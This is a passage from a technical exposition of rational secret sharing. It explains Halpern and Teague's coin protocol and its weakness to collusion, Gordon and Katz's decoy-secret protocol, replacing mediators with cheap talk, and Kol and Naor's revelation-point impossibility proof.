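The players need private channels to one another too. If everyone could see the bits in step 1, anyone could combine the two bits a player sent and recover its coin. The players would then know when all three coins had landed 1, and each would withhold its share. Kol and Naor give this reliance on private channels as the reason M(α) falls outside their impossibility proof, which covers protocols with neither private channels nor an online dealer.

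Players must send their shares simultaneously in step 3. A player who could wait for the others would keep its share if two shares arrived and send it if none did, so it would never risk a failed cheat. Halpern and Teague call their timing assumptions critical and conjecture that no protocol of the kind they want exists when messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive.

Because the shares are signed, the protocol must also assume that players have limited computing power. Reyzin points out that a rational player might first try to forge the dealer's signature and follow the protocol only if that failed. A successful forger could send a false share and leave the others with a false secret. Forgery is very unlikely to succeed, but the model attaches no penalty to trying, so following the protocol from the start is not quite an equilibrium. As one response, Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues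 (2025) propose in *Pseudo-Equilibria* a version of Nash equilibrium that ignores gains from events too improbable for a player to notice.

Choosing α also requires knowledge of the players' payoffs. Halpern and Teague say that a rough idea is enough, since any sufficiently small α works, and they consider this requirement reasonable in practice. But α has to be low enough to deter the player most tempted to cheat, and a smaller α means more rounds. If a designer allows for a U+ of 100 when it is really 4, the protocol will take over 6,000 extra rounds on average. Halpern and Teague left open whether a single protocol could work for all payoffs, and Asharov and Lindell later found that the answer depends on the number of players.

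### Two players against the third

M(α) protects only against a player who cheats alone. Abraham and colleagues describe the equilibrium as 1-resilient, meaning that it is not guaranteed to hold if two or more players deviate together. Two players who share what they know can always keep the secret from the third.

Suppose players 1 and 2 collude. Player 3 sends one of them a₃ and the other b₃, so together they know c₃ as soon as step 1 ends. They also hold two of the three shares, so they learn the secret whenever player 3 sends its share.

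Player 3 sends its share in two of the eight cases. If the coins are 0, 0, 1, the instructions tell players 1 and 2 to send nothing. They learn the secret and player 3 does not, and they have broken no rule apart from talking to each other. If the coins are 1, 1, 1, players 1 and 2 are supposed to send their shares, but they know all three coins and can both withhold them. Player 3 then sees p = 1 and only one share, its own. The count in step 4 would detect one missing share, but with two missing, the iteration looks the same to player 3 as one in which only its coin was 1, so it asks for a restart without suspecting anything.

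The colluders can learn the secret before player 3 even if they never withhold a share. At α = 0.36, the case 0, 0, 1 is about three times as likely as 1, 1, 1, so they learn it first with a probability of 76%. Reducing α to discourage lone cheats raises this probability, to about 99% at α = 0.091.

The colluders also don't need to withhold if they always set their coins to 0. Then p = c₃, and player 3 sends its share whenever its coin is 1. With α = 0.36, this takes fewer than three iterations on average. Player 3 receives only messages that honest players could have sent.

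For larger groups, using leaders makes collusion more damaging. Once the designated players have handed over their shares, the three leaders together hold m shares. Gordon and Katz point out a second equilibrium in which the leaders recover the secret and never send it to the rest. Each leader prefers this outcome because fewer others learn the secret. In 50-out-of-100 sharing, three people could therefore learn a secret that the dealer meant only groups of at least fifty to recover. Two leaders could do the same by using the attack on M(α) against the third.

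It is less certain that selfish players would manage to collude. Wallrabenstein and Clifton (2014), in *Realizable Rational Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols*, accept that nobody can stop players from talking privately outside a protocol. But they argue that colluders who each want the secret for themselves have no reason to give one another their shares, so coalitions tend to break up. Using a model in which each player acts only for itself, they prove that Halpern and Teague's protocol is secure even with private channels between all players.

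This argument works if the colluders wait until player 3 has sent its share, because each of them then needs only the other's share, as in the original two-player problem. But they could swap shares at the start of each iteration. If player 1 took player 2's share and gave nothing back, player 2 could refuse to send its bits in step 1. Player 3 would then stop before sending its share, and player 1 would have gained nothing. The threat to stop playing, which deters a lone player from cheating in M(α), can also deter colluders from cheating each other.

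The colluders may also have no conflicting interests. Abraham and colleagues note that one person may control several players, for instance by hijacking computers on a network, or may get other players to help through threats or payments. M(α) does not protect against someone who controls two of the three players.

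## Gordon and Katz's two-player protocol with decoy secrets

M(α) uses the players' own coin tosses to hide which iteration is decisive. This cannot work with two players, because each would know its own coin and the exclusive-or of both, and could work out the other's coin. Gordon and Katz have the dealer toss the coin instead. In most iterations the dealer shares a decoy, a value that everyone knows cannot be the secret. A player cannot tell from its own share whether the dealer has shared the decoy or the secret. The protocol works for two players and for larger groups with any threshold. Abraham and colleagues had the idea independently in the same year.

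### The protocol step by step

The dealer works with a range of numbers slightly larger than the set of possible secrets, and the leftover numbers serve as decoys. For two players, each iteration goes as follows:

1. With probability β, the dealer splits the true secret by Shamir's method. Otherwise it splits a decoy. It sends each player one signed share privately.
2. Both players broadcast their shares simultaneously.
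3. If the shares give a possible secret, that is the secret and the players stop. If they give a decoy, the players go on to a new iteration with fresh shares. If one player stayed silent, the other never sends a share again.

Suppose the secret is one of the numbers 0 to 10 and the arithmetic is modulo 13, which leaves 11 and 12 as decoys. Here are two things the dealer might do:

| Dealer shares | Line | Player 1's share | Player 2's share |
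|---|---|---|---|
| The secret, 7 | 7 + 3x | 10 | 0 |
| A decoy, 12 | 12 + 11x | 10 | 8 |

Player 1 holds 10 in both cases. Because the dealer picks the slope at random, every share is equally likely, whatever value the dealer is sharing. So after seeing its share, a player still assigns a probability of exactly β to the dealer sharing the real secret.

The dealer's signature must cover the iteration number as well as the share. Otherwise player 2 could keep a share of 8 from an earlier iteration and send it when its real share is 0. Player 1 would combine 10 with 8, get the decoy 12 and continue, while player 2 would combine 10 with 0 and get the secret.

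In a longer version of the paper, Gordon and Katz do not assume that the dealer listens to the broadcasts. If somebody cheats, the players stop broadcasting but the dealer keeps issuing shares forever, which Gordon and Katz call "a bit unsatisfying". The players could tell the dealer about the cheating, but a player never gains by doing so, because it would end any chance that the others relent.

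### The condition on β

If player 2 follows the protocol and player 1 withholds its share, player 1 learns the secret alone with probability β. Otherwise player 2 stops and nobody learns it. Withholding does not pay as long as

βU+ + (1 − β)U− < U,

so β must be below the aborting threshold c, with L equal to U−. In the running example, β must be below 1/4, and the players need more than four iterations on average. At β = 0.24, withholding has an expected payoff of 0.96, against 1 for cooperating. Waiting for a later iteration before cheating does not help, because each new iteration offers the same gamble.

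This calculation leaves out the chance that a player whose cheat has failed will guess the secret. Abraham and colleagues allow for guesses in a version where the secret is any number except 0, and 0 is the only decoy. With arithmetic modulo 11 there are ten possible secrets, so a failed cheat is still worth up to 0.4 on average. A successful cheat is worth 3.7 rather than 4, since the other player may guess correctly too. The limit on β then falls from 0.25 to 0.6/3.3, or about 0.18. The correction is negligible for a secret as long as an encryption key.

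The condition matters only if exactly m players take part. With more than m, one silent player cannot keep the secret from the others. Withholding then earns U at best, and U− whenever the dealer has shared a decoy, so it lowers the player's expected payoff for any β below 1. In the simple 2-out-of-3 exchange, by contrast, a player lost nothing by being the only one to stay silent.

### Comparison with the three-player coin protocol

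Halpern and Teague count the dealing and the final check as rounds, which gives M(α) five rounds per iteration. By the same count, the decoy protocol has three. These are the expected costs when α and β are at their limits, with U = 1 and U− = 0:

| U+ | c | M(α): iterations | M(α): rounds | Decoys: iterations | Decoys: rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 20 | 102 | 4 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 64 | 320 | 10 | 30 |
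| 100 | 0.01 | about 1,310 | about 6,560 | 100 | 300 |

The expected number of iterations grows in proportion to 1/c in the decoy protocol and roughly as 1/c^1.5 in M(α). M(α) takes longer because, for small α, a cheat succeeds with probability close to α², but an honest iteration reveals the secret with probability only α³. With decoys, both probabilities are β. Long runs are also much rarer with decoys. At β = 0.24, the chance of still not having the secret after 100 iterations is about one in a trillion, compared with nearly 1% for M(α) at a similar level of temptation.

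The dealer needs a private channel to each player, but the players need none to one another. Larger groups need no leaders, and the protocol works for a threshold of two even if only two players appear.

It also resists collusion better than M(α), which two of the three players can defeat by working out the third player's coin together. In 3-out-of-3 sharing with decoys, two colluders cannot learn anything from their two shares about what the dealer has shared, so they face the same gamble as a lone cheat. Reyzin says that the protocol withstands any coalition of fewer than m players while the dealer is online.

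### How it escapes Corollary 3.1

Corollary 3.1, which was meant to rule out every two-player protocol, assumes that the dealer always shares the true secret. Gordon and Katz call this assumption implicit, but Halpern and Teague state it explicitly when they set up their model. In it, the dealer may issue many sharings in succession, and a player with m shares from the same sharing can compute the secret.

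Decoys make the assumption unnecessary. At β = 0.24, a player who has just received the other's share has a 76% chance of finding a decoy, so sending a share in one iteration can lead to receiving one in the next. Theorem 3.1 still applies, so the dealer must not announce when it will stop.

To show that the recommended strategy survives deletion, Gordon and Katz take any two deterministic strategies for player 1 and find an iteration in which they first differ, with one sending and the other staying silent. There are two ways for player 2 to behave that reverse the ranking:

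- Player 2 stays silent in that iteration and cooperates afterward only if player 1 was silent too. Silence is then better for player 1.
- Player 2 sends its share in that iteration and cooperates afterward only if player 1 also sent. Sending is then better, by the same calculation that limits β.

Neither strategy dominates the other, and Gordon and Katz conclude in the published paper that no strategy is ever deleted. This is slightly too strong, because a player who already knows the secret can only lose by continuing to broadcast. They correct the claim in the longer version, where they thank Halpern for comments on the proof. The first step in that version deletes strategies in which a player keeps broadcasting after learning the secret or falsely tells the dealer that it has been revealed. They argue that no other strategies are deleted.

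Comparing strategies in pairs can miss some dominated strategies, because a random mixture of several strategies can dominate one that no single strategy dominates. The recommended strategy mostly avoids this problem because, against a partner who follows the protocol, it gives a strictly higher payoff than any strategy that might withhold a share before the secret is revealed.

### Other equilibria

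Gordon and Katz mistakenly remark that when every share is needed, no player prefers another Nash equilibrium to the recommended one. In one counterexample, both players expect player 1 to stay silent in the first iteration while player 2 sends, and both to follow the protocol from then on. If player 2 does not send, player 1 will never cooperate.

At β = 0.24, player 1 has a 24% chance of learning the secret alone and otherwise gets 1, for an expected payoff of 0.24 × 4 + 0.76 × 1 = 1.72. Player 2 expects only 0.76 but would get 0 by refusing to send. Neither can gain by changing its own strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and player 1 prefers it to the recommended one. The equilibrium does not depend on U−− equaling U−, since player 2 would still do better by sending if U−− were as low as −3. Reyzin also lists the existence of other equilibria among the protocol's limitations.

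In effect, player 1 gets one free attempt to cheat. By the same calculation, withholding would be worth 1.72 to a cheat who could count on a second chance, so the players must never resume after a silence. Yet after a failed cheat, both would do better to resume than to stay silent forever, so the threat works only if each expects the other to carry it out. The rule is also harsh on an unreliable network, where a single lost message looks like cheating and keeps both players from learning the secret.

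### Replacing the dealer with secure computation

So far the dealer has to be online. Gordon and Katz remove it with secure computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let people compute a function of their private inputs while each learns only its own output. The dealer splits the true secret once, signs the shares, hands them out and leaves. In each iteration, the players then do the following:

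1. They run a secure computation, with their original signed shares as inputs. It checks the signatures and recovers the secret internally without showing it to anyone. With probability β, it splits the secret afresh. Otherwise it splits a decoy. Each player receives one new share.
2. They broadcast the new shares simultaneously.
3. If the result is a decoy, they erase the new shares and start again from the original ones.

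The computation must keep the original shares private and hide whether the new ones belong to the secret or a decoy. It must also prevent players from changing β or entering a false input. The new shares need signatures, or a player could broadcast a fake one. Gordon and Katz suggest that the dealer also split its signing key among the players, so that the computation can sign each new share together with the iteration number.

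The computation does not need to be fair. In ordinary secure computation, a player may receive its output first and then quit, leaving the others with nothing. This would bring back the original problem if the output were the secret. Here the output is a single share of something that is probably a decoy, and it is useless without the other shares.

A player who aborts during the computation therefore gains nothing and loses the chance to learn the secret. In the published version, the others respond by ending the protocol for good. In the longer version, they stop broadcasting but keep running the computation in every later iteration, just as the online dealer would keep issuing shares. Either way, if nobody relents, the aborting player gets U− instead of U.

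Gordon and Katz call the method conceptually simple but inefficient, since every iteration requires a complete secure computation. They give only a sketch, and its guarantee depends on the kind of security:

- **Unconditional security** holds however much computing power a player has. Gordon and Katz say that the protocol is then still a Nash equilibrium that survives deletion, but the players need private channels to one another. Reyzin adds that the standard method tolerates coalitions of at most a third of the players. This rules out two-player groups, in which one cheat is half the group.
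- **Computational security** assumes that players cannot solve certain hard problems. Gordon and Katz propose limiting each player to a fixed number of computing steps and allowing a small probability that the security fails, but they leave the formal analysis to future work.

For two players, the exact equilibrium that contradicts Corollary 3.1 still needs an online dealer. Kol and Naor later proved that this is unavoidable if the shares are bounded in size.

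The same construction lets players jointly compute a function of their private inputs. They first compute shares of the answer, then run the iterations with a decoy that the function can never produce. As with Halpern and Teague's version, this does not stop a player from lying about its input.

### What the protocol still requires

Decoys do not help if the players speak in turn, because the second speaker can check for a decoy before deciding whether to send its own share. It takes no risk, so no value of β deters it from withholding that share. Replacing the dealer does not change this, because the players still have to reveal the new shares simultaneously. Fuchsbauer and colleagues later designed protocols that do not need simultaneous channels.

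To set β, the designer must also know roughly what cheating is worth to the most tempted player. If the designer chooses β = 0.24 for a U+ of 4 and it is really 5, withholding has an expected payoff of 1.2 and the protocol fails. A very small β is safer but slower, though the slowdown is smaller than in M(α). Allowing for a U+ of 100 when it is really 4 means about 100 iterations instead of four. Katz later called the assumption that players know one another's payoffs "rather strong" and said it was preferable to avoid it.

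Even with an online dealer, the protocol relies on signatures that a player with enough computing power could forge. The computational version without a dealer also requires the secure computation to stay unbroken for as long as the players continue. Kol and Naor object that this reliance on cryptography creates a very distant last round, from which players can reason backward.

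## Replacing a mediator by talk among the players

Abraham and colleagues arrived at decoys differently from Gordon and Katz. They first wrote a protocol for players with a trusted mediator, then had the players do the mediator's work by exchanging messages. The second step is not specific to secret sharing, so they also asked when players in any game can do without a mediator. The answer depends on how many players might collude and how many might have unforeseen aims.

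### Coalitions and players with unknown aims

A set of strategies is a k-resilient equilibrium if no group of up to k players can make any of its members better off by changing their strategies together. With k = 1 this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. For larger k the standard is demanding, because the equilibrium must withstand even plans that benefit one colluder at the others' expense and plans that the colluders would be tempted to betray. Wallrabenstein and Clifton's argument that selfish coalitions break up therefore cannot be used to show that a protocol is k-resilient.

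Some players may not respond to the expected incentives. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, a selfish user had no reason to offer files, and nearly 70% of users offered none, but the top 1% of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. A player might also be a saboteur or a faulty computer. A set of strategies is t-immune if no group of up to t players can lower anyone else's payoff, whatever the group does. It is (k, t)-robust if it is t-immune and no coalition of up to k players can gain, even with the help of up to t others who behave arbitrarily.

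### Secret sharing with a mediator

In the protocol of Abraham and colleagues, the secret is the value at 0 of a polynomial f and can be any number except 0.

1. The players send their signed shares to the mediator, who recovers f.
2. In each round, the mediator tosses a coin that lands 1 with probability α and draws a random polynomial g, of the same degree as f, with g(0) = 0. It privately sends player i the value at i of f + g if the coin is 1, and of g alone if the coin is 0.
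3. The players send these values to one another simultaneously. If the polynomial through them is not 0 at 0, they have the secret. If it is 0, they ask the mediator for another round. If a value is missing or the values do not fit together, they stop for good.

As in Gordon and Katz's protocol, a coalition of fewer than m players faces the same gamble as a single cheating player. Setting α below the aborting threshold, with the small correction for guessing, deters the coalition too. In n-out-of-n sharing, the protocol therefore resists coalitions of up to n − 1 players.

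The mediator does not sign the values, so colluders can also lie about them. With three players who need all three values v₁, v₂ and v₃, the result is 3v₁ − 3v₂ + v₃. If players 1 and 2 both add 5 to their values, the result stays the same. If their lies change the result, player 3 may take a false number for the secret and stop. The colluders then know the secret only if the coin was 1, which is the same gamble as staying silent. This assumes that a player gains nothing extra when another accepts a false secret.

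If m is at most n − k, the honest players have enough shares without the coalition's and only need to recognise lies. The mediator can then use a fair coin, which reduces the expected length to two rounds. For each pair of players i and j, the mediator draws random numbers b and y. It gives y to player i, and gives player j both b and the sum bh + y, where h is player i's value. Player i must send h and y together. To pass off a different h, player i would have to adjust y to match without knowing b, which succeeds with probability about 1/p when the arithmetic is modulo p. With the example payoffs, lying is not worthwhile if it succeeds less than one time in seven, so even p = 11 is enough.

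The players don't need these checks if m is at most n − 2k. Suppose two of the seven players in 3-out-of-7 sharing lie. The true quadratic still passes through the other five values. A false quadratic meets the true one in at most two places, so it fits at most four values, two true ones and the two lies. Everyone can therefore identify the true quadratic because it fits five. Lying achieves nothing, so the designer doesn't need to know the payoffs. Setting m = k + 1 meets the condition whenever k is less than n/3, which answers, for large enough groups, Halpern and Teague's question about whether a single protocol can work for all payoffs.

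The coin is then almost unnecessary, because the mediator could send the original shares in the first round and the result would still be a k-resilient equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues keep the coin because a protocol with a fixed ending does not survive iterated deletion.

### Removing the mediator from secret sharing

The players replace the mediator by running a secure computation in each round. Each player supplies its share, some random bits, a random polynomial that is 0 at 0, and a random mask. The computation combines everyone's bits into the coin and adds the polynomials to make g. It then masks the new values and outputs them all, so each player can read only its own. The coin and g are random if at least one player is honest.

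The bound on k depends on what else is available:

- If k < m ≤ n − 2k, the players need neither cryptography nor knowledge of the payoffs.
- If k < m ≤ n − k, the designer must know the payoffs.
- If k < m ≤ n, the players also need cryptography, and a coalition may be able to gain a small amount ε because the cryptography could fail.

The last case includes two players, for whom Halpern and Teague had mistakenly ruled out any protocol.

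### How many players it takes in general

In the general problem, each player has private information and makes one move, and the moves determine the payoffs. A mediator can collect the information and privately advise each player on a move. Game theorists call conversation without a mediator before the moves "cheap talk", because it doesn't itself change the payoffs or bind anyone. Talk replaces the mediator if it leads to the same moves with the same probabilities and following the instructions is still a (k, t)-robust equilibrium.

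Some of the results require a punishment strategy, which leaves any k + t players worse off than in the equilibrium if all the other players adopt it. In secret sharing, players can punish a cheater by refusing to continue.

*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) gives the following thresholds for synchronous networks, in which messages take exactly one round. All assume private channels between players. The last two columns give the smallest group that meets each condition.

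| Condition | What it requires | Result | k = 1, t = 0 | k = 1, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | Nothing further | Exact, with a time limit | 4 | 7 |
| n > 2k + 3t | Known payoffs, punishment | Exact, with no time limit | 3 | 6 |
| n > 2k + 2t | Known payoffs, broadcast | Within ε | 3 | 5 |
| n > k + 3t | Known payoffs, cryptography | Within ε | 2 | 5 |
| n > k + t | Known payoffs, cryptography, a trusted directory of public keys | Within ε | 2 | 3 |

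In the third row, the payoffs determine only how small the chance of failure must be. In the last two rows, a punishment is optional, but without one the expected time can grow as ε shrinks.

The 2006 paper only conjectured that its thresholds could not be improved. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern prove that each of the first four conditions is necessary given the means listed beside it. These are worst-case results, meaning that a group that is too small cannot reproduce some equilibria without the mediator, but may still be able to do so in a particular game.

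The first two rows follow from counting shares. When k = t = 1, two players may conspire, so the players share every private number with a quadratic, which two shares are not enough to determine. If both conspirators lie, a false quadratic can fit at most four values, namely the two lies and two true values. With seven players, the true quadratic fits five values and can be identified, as in the 3-out-of-7 example. With six, it fits only four, so a false quadratic can fit just as many.

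Six players can instead insist on a quadratic that fits five of the six values. A malicious player who lies alone cannot stop them, because five true values remain. If a selfish player lies as well, no quadratic fits five values, so the others know that someone has cheated and can punish. With five players, the same rule would require a quadratic that fits four values, and a false quadratic can do that. In general, the first method requires n − (k + t) > 2(k + t), and the second requires n − t > 2(k + t).

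### A possibility proof

Most of the proof for n > 3k + 3t comes from a secure-computation protocol that Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson published in 1988, without considering payoffs at all:

1. Each player splits its private information among all the players, using polynomials of degree k + t.
2. The players carry out the mediator's calculation on the shares. To add two shared numbers, each player adds its own two shares. Multiplying takes further messages.
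3. The players end up with shares of the advice meant for each of them. They send player i their shares of its advice, and player i corrects up to k + t false ones.

A coalition can still lie about its private information or ignore the advice, as it could with a mediator. Cheating in the talk lets it achieve nothing more than that. If it can't gain by deviating when there is a mediator, it can't gain by deviating in the talk either, so the same protocol works for every set of payoffs under which the mediated version is an equilibrium.

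### An impossibility proof

Three players can replace a mediator if they have a punishment, but Abraham, Dolev and Halpern prove that they cannot always do so within a fixed number of rounds. The game in their proof is essentially 2-out-of-3 sharing of a secret bit, with unsigned shares. At the end, each player names a bit and gets a payoff of 1 if all three are right, 2 if it is right and someone else is wrong, and −3 if it is wrong.

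Suppose a protocol always ends by some fixed round. Let b be the first round by which all three players are certain to know the secret. Then in some run, one player, say player 1, does not know the secret just before round b. Player 1's observations so far fit both a case A, in which the secret is 0, and a case B, in which it is 1.

Suppose that from round b onwards player 2 behaves as it would in case A, and player 3 as it would in case B. Player 1 sees the same thing whichever case is real, so in at least one of them it must sometimes name the wrong bit. If it does so in case A, player 2 is following the protocol and only player 3 is lying. Player 3 loses nothing by lying, because the others send their round-b messages before they can react to the lie, and those messages are enough for player 3 to learn the secret. Player 3 always gets at least 1 and sometimes 2, so the protocol is not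 an equilibrium. If player 1 errs in case B instead, player 2 gains by lying.

This result resembles Halpern and Teague's theorem about a known last round, but it needs only Nash equilibrium, not iterated deletion, because the shares are unsigned. One player can announce a false share, leaving the others with three points that do not lie on a line. If the shares were signed, the one-round 2-out-of-3 exchange would be a Nash equilibrium. The result also shows that a time-limited protocol for three players, which the economist Elchanan Ben-Porath published in 2003, cannot work in general.

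The proof that small groups need to know the payoffs uses Byzantine agreement, the problem of getting honest computers to agree on a value when others may be faulty. If a third or more may be faulty, every protocol with a finite expected running time has some chance of failing. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern construct a game that rewards players who declare themselves faulty and then prevent agreement. A large enough reward makes sabotage worthwhile however small the protocol's chance of failure, so no single protocol works for all rewards.

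### What the thresholds leave out

Where a threshold relies on punishment, players might not carry it out, since punishing may hurt them too. Ben-Porath required the punishment itself to be a Nash equilibrium. In secret sharing, mutual silence meets this requirement when every share is needed. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern expect that the same requirement would make the threats in their protocols credible, but say they have not checked this carefully.

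They also acknowledge that their results replace trust in a mediator with trust in other things. Three companies could hire an auditing firm as a mediator. Without one, they must trust their private channels and, in the smallest groups, whoever set up the directory of keys. The authors think that people who meet on the internet in constantly changing groups may find this easier than agreeing on a mediator.

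### Selfish and malicious players together

In *Rationality and Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Party Computation*, Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos independently studied groups in which some players are selfish and a malicious adversary controls the rest. Their protocol needs only simultaneous broadcast and cryptography. In each iteration, a secure computation shares either the answer or a decoy, with equal probability, and any m = ⌈n/2⌉ shares can recover it. The players broadcast their shares with proofs that the shares are correct. The protocol tolerates up to ⌈n/2⌉ − 2 malicious players.

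With seven players, m is 4 and two may be malicious. If one of the five selfish players stays silent, the other four still have enough shares to recover the answer. The silence can only end the protocol early, during a decoy iteration. The designer therefore doesn't need to know how much a player would gain by cheating. This would no longer work with three malicious players, because they could give their shares to one selfish player. That player would then have four shares and no reason to continue, and the other three selfish players could never recover the answer.

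For a single selfish cheat, this is the same threshold as n > 2k + 2t with k = 1, but the guarantee is different. The protocol stops if a player receives a private message from another selfish player. This discourages collusion but lets one malicious player make everyone abort, so that nobody learns the answer. The protocol is therefore not t-immune, although it does prevent the adversary from learning the answer while denying it to the others. Abraham and colleagues add that its definition of a near-equilibrium is looser than theirs, since it allows a player to gain any amount in rare runs.

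Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos also have to restrict which functions the players compute. A selfish player who receives the malicious players' inputs must still learn nothing about the answer, and the malicious players must be unable to change the answer. Few ordinary functions qualify, but recovering a secret from suitable shares does.

### Messages that can take any length of time

All the protocols so far rely on rounds. In an asynchronous network, every message arrives eventually but may take arbitrarily long, so a player cannot tell whether another player has sent nothing or the message is delayed. Halpern and Teague believed that rational secret sharing was impossible in such a network. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern say they had assumed that replacing mediators was impossible there too, until they found that many of their methods seemed to work.

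*Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) shows how players can replace a mediator by talking among themselves when messages may be delayed. Nobody knows the probabilities of different delays, so the paper requires the strategies to be an equilibrium for every possible pattern of delivery. If the talk never ends and a player is left waiting, either the game assigns that player a default move or someone carries out instructions the player left in advance, like a will. These instructions can include the punishment, which deters players from causing the deadlock.

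These are the thresholds without broadcast or cryptography:

| | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | n > 3k + 3t | n > 4k + 4t |
| Within ε | n > 3k + 3t | n > 3k + 3t |
| Exact, with punishment | n > 2k + 3t | n > 3k + 4t |
| Within ε, with punishment | n > 2k + 3t | n > 2k + 3t |

Players who accept a small error therefore don't need a larger group than before, but the last row requires a harsher punishment, one that works against 2k + 2t players.

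The extra k + t players in the first row make up for messages that a player cannot wait for. Suppose one of five players may cheat, and they share each number as points on a straight line. The cheater might never send its value, so a player must be able to act on four values. One of these may be false, but the other three lie on the true line, and a false line can fit only two. With four players, a player would have to act on three values. Perhaps only two of them would be true, and a false line could also fit two, so the player could not tell which line was true.

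Geffner and Halpern (2021), in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems*, prove that the 4k + 4t threshold is the best possible. In their central example, four players try to compute the majority of their bits. All the bits are 0, but if the network delays player 4 long enough, player 3 can sometimes make players 1 and 2 output 1. Whether 3k + 4t is also the best possible remained open.

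These theorems do not settle Halpern and Teague's formal conjecture, which concerned protocols that survive iterated deletion. The asynchronous results require only an equilibrium, and some cases are easy by that standard. In 2-out-of-5 sharing, everyone can send their share and wait until three of the shares lie on a line. One player can neither prevent this nor fake it, however long the messages take. Halpern and Teague had already rejected equilibria of this kind on synchronous networks. Even the lowest asynchronous threshold requires three players, so two players cannot meet any of them.

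## Kol and Naor's proof that shares of bounded size are not enough

Gordon and Katz's decoy protocol gives two players an exact Nash equilibrium, but it needs an online dealer. Kol and Naor proved that no protocol can remove the need for an online dealer if the length of the shares is bounded, even if the game can run for any number of rounds. In any such protocol, play can reach a point where everyone knows the next round will reveal the secret, and rival players then have no reason to send anything.

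### A stricter standard than iterated deletion

Kol and Naor prefer strict Nash equilibrium to iterated deletion. In a strict equilibrium, any player who deviates alone ends up worse off, so following the protocol is still the best choice for a player who is slightly unsure what the others will do.

In the decoy protocol with β = 0.1, withholding a share in the first iteration is worth 0.4 and cooperating is worth 1, a margin of 0.6. A 1% chance that the other player does something unexpected changes either figure by at most 0.04. Kol and Naor write as if one margin covered every deviation, but in a game with no fixed end the margin depends on when the player deviates. A player who plans to withhold only in iteration 100 gives up about 0.00002, because the game will probably be over by then. If the game does reach iteration 100, the player would again lose 0.6 by withholding, so it matters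 that Kol and Naor also require their own protocol to remain strict after any history it can produce.

Strictness needs a proviso because a player who has learned the secret can either quit at once or send one more pointless message and then quit. In equilibrium everyone learns the secret either way, so the payoffs are equal, and this tie alone would keep any protocol from being strict. Kol and Naor therefore compare a protocol only with "linger avoiding" strategies, in which a player quits as soon as it knows the secret. Quitting at that point never lowers a player's payoff, and it helps if the game happens to end after that round.

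They treat strictness as sufficient for a sound protocol, not as necessary. Their main impossibility theorem assumes only a linger-avoiding Nash equilibrium.

### Revelation points

In Kol and Naor's model, the dealer hands out shares and leaves, and the players can communicate only by broadcasting. They may send any message, including a false one. A transcript is the list of everything they have broadcast so far. The transcripts a protocol can produce form a tree that starts from the empty transcript and branches at each round into all the transcripts that could come next. A player knows the secret after a transcript if only one secret is compatible with both the transcript and the player's share.

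A revelation point is a transcript with two properties:

- for some possible set of shares, at least one player does not yet know the secret
- after every transcript that could come next, all players know the secret, whatever their shares

Suppose a dealer tries to pack the decoy protocol into two shares and leave. The secret is a number from 1 to 10, and 0 is the decoy. The dealer prepares three pairs of random numbers, one for each round, and each pair adds up to either the secret or 0 modulo 11. With probability 1/10, the first pair carries the secret. Failing that, the second carries it with probability 1/10, and otherwise the third does. Here is one possible deal, with 7 as the secret:

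| Round | Player 1 sends | Player 2 sends | Sum modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

In the first two rounds, a player who withholds its number has only a one-in-ten chance of learning the secret alone. But after two zeros, both players know that the third pair carries the secret. This transcript is a revelation point, and withholding now brings a payoff of 4 instead of 1. A player who plans from the start to cooperate for two rounds and withhold in the third has an expected payoff of 0.19 × 1 + 0.81 × 4 = 3.43, ignoring lucky guesses. The protocol is therefore not an equilibrium.

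The same temptation to stay silent exists at every revelation point. A silent player still hears the others and already knows what its own message would have said. It therefore learns the secret whether or not it speaks, and speaking can only help its rivals.

### Two players learn together or not at all

Kol and Naor prove in Theorem 4.1 that if there are finitely many possible shares, every linger-avoiding Nash equilibrium in which all players learn the secret has a revelation point. The theorem also applies to jointly computing any non-constant function, with the players' private inputs in place of shares. Kol and Naor assume "strictly competitive" payoffs, which means that a player prefers learning the secret to not learning it, would rather learn it when somebody else does not than when everyone does, and, if it learns the secret, cares only about how many players do.

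The proof is easiest to follow with two players. Suppose their shares are fixed and neither player yet knows the secret. In the next round, player 1 might send a′ and player 2 might send b′, after which both know the secret. They might instead send a and b, after which at least one of them, say player 2, still does not know it. Because the players choose their messages independently, they might also send a and b′. Player 1 then learns the secret from b′, but player 2 receives a and still does not know it.

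This would happen if each player tossed a private coin and sent its share only on heads. If one player tossed heads and the other tails, the player with tails would learn the secret alone.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can learn the secret before the other. Suppose player 1 did. Since player 2 does not yet know the secret, player 1 could have held another share that fits everything it has said but leads to a different secret. Player 1 can pretend to hold that share from now on, and there is some chance that player 2 will accept the false secret. If player 2 detects the pretence, player 1 loses nothing, because it already knows the true secret. So for any fixed pair of shares, either all the possible next messages reveal the secret to both players or none of them reveals it to either.

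### The path to a revelation point

The proof now follows the tree from the empty transcript:

1. Pick a pair of shares whose holders do not yet know the secret. Follow one way the game could go with those shares until the round in which they learn it. Call the transcript just before that round p.
2. If every transcript that could follow p informs both players, whatever their shares, p is a revelation point.
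3. Otherwise, move to a next transcript that leaves the holders of some other shares ignorant. Players with the shares picked in step 1 either could not have produced this transcript or know the secret by now and are about to quit. If the game continues, everyone can rule those shares out. Return to step 1.

Each pass rules out at least one pair of shares. There are finitely many pairs, so the process has to end, and it can end only at a revelation point.

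In the three-pair deal, the first pass might pick shares that carry the secret in round 1. The empty transcript is not a revelation point, because the first two numbers could also add up to 0. The proof moves to a transcript where they do, such as 4 and 7, which rules out every deal with the secret in the first pair. The second pass does the same for the second pair and reaches a transcript in which both pairs add up to 0. With 300 pairs instead of three, the path would be longer but end the same way. Random choices during play can also make the game longer, but they cannot replace the possibilities the players have ruled out.

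### More than two players

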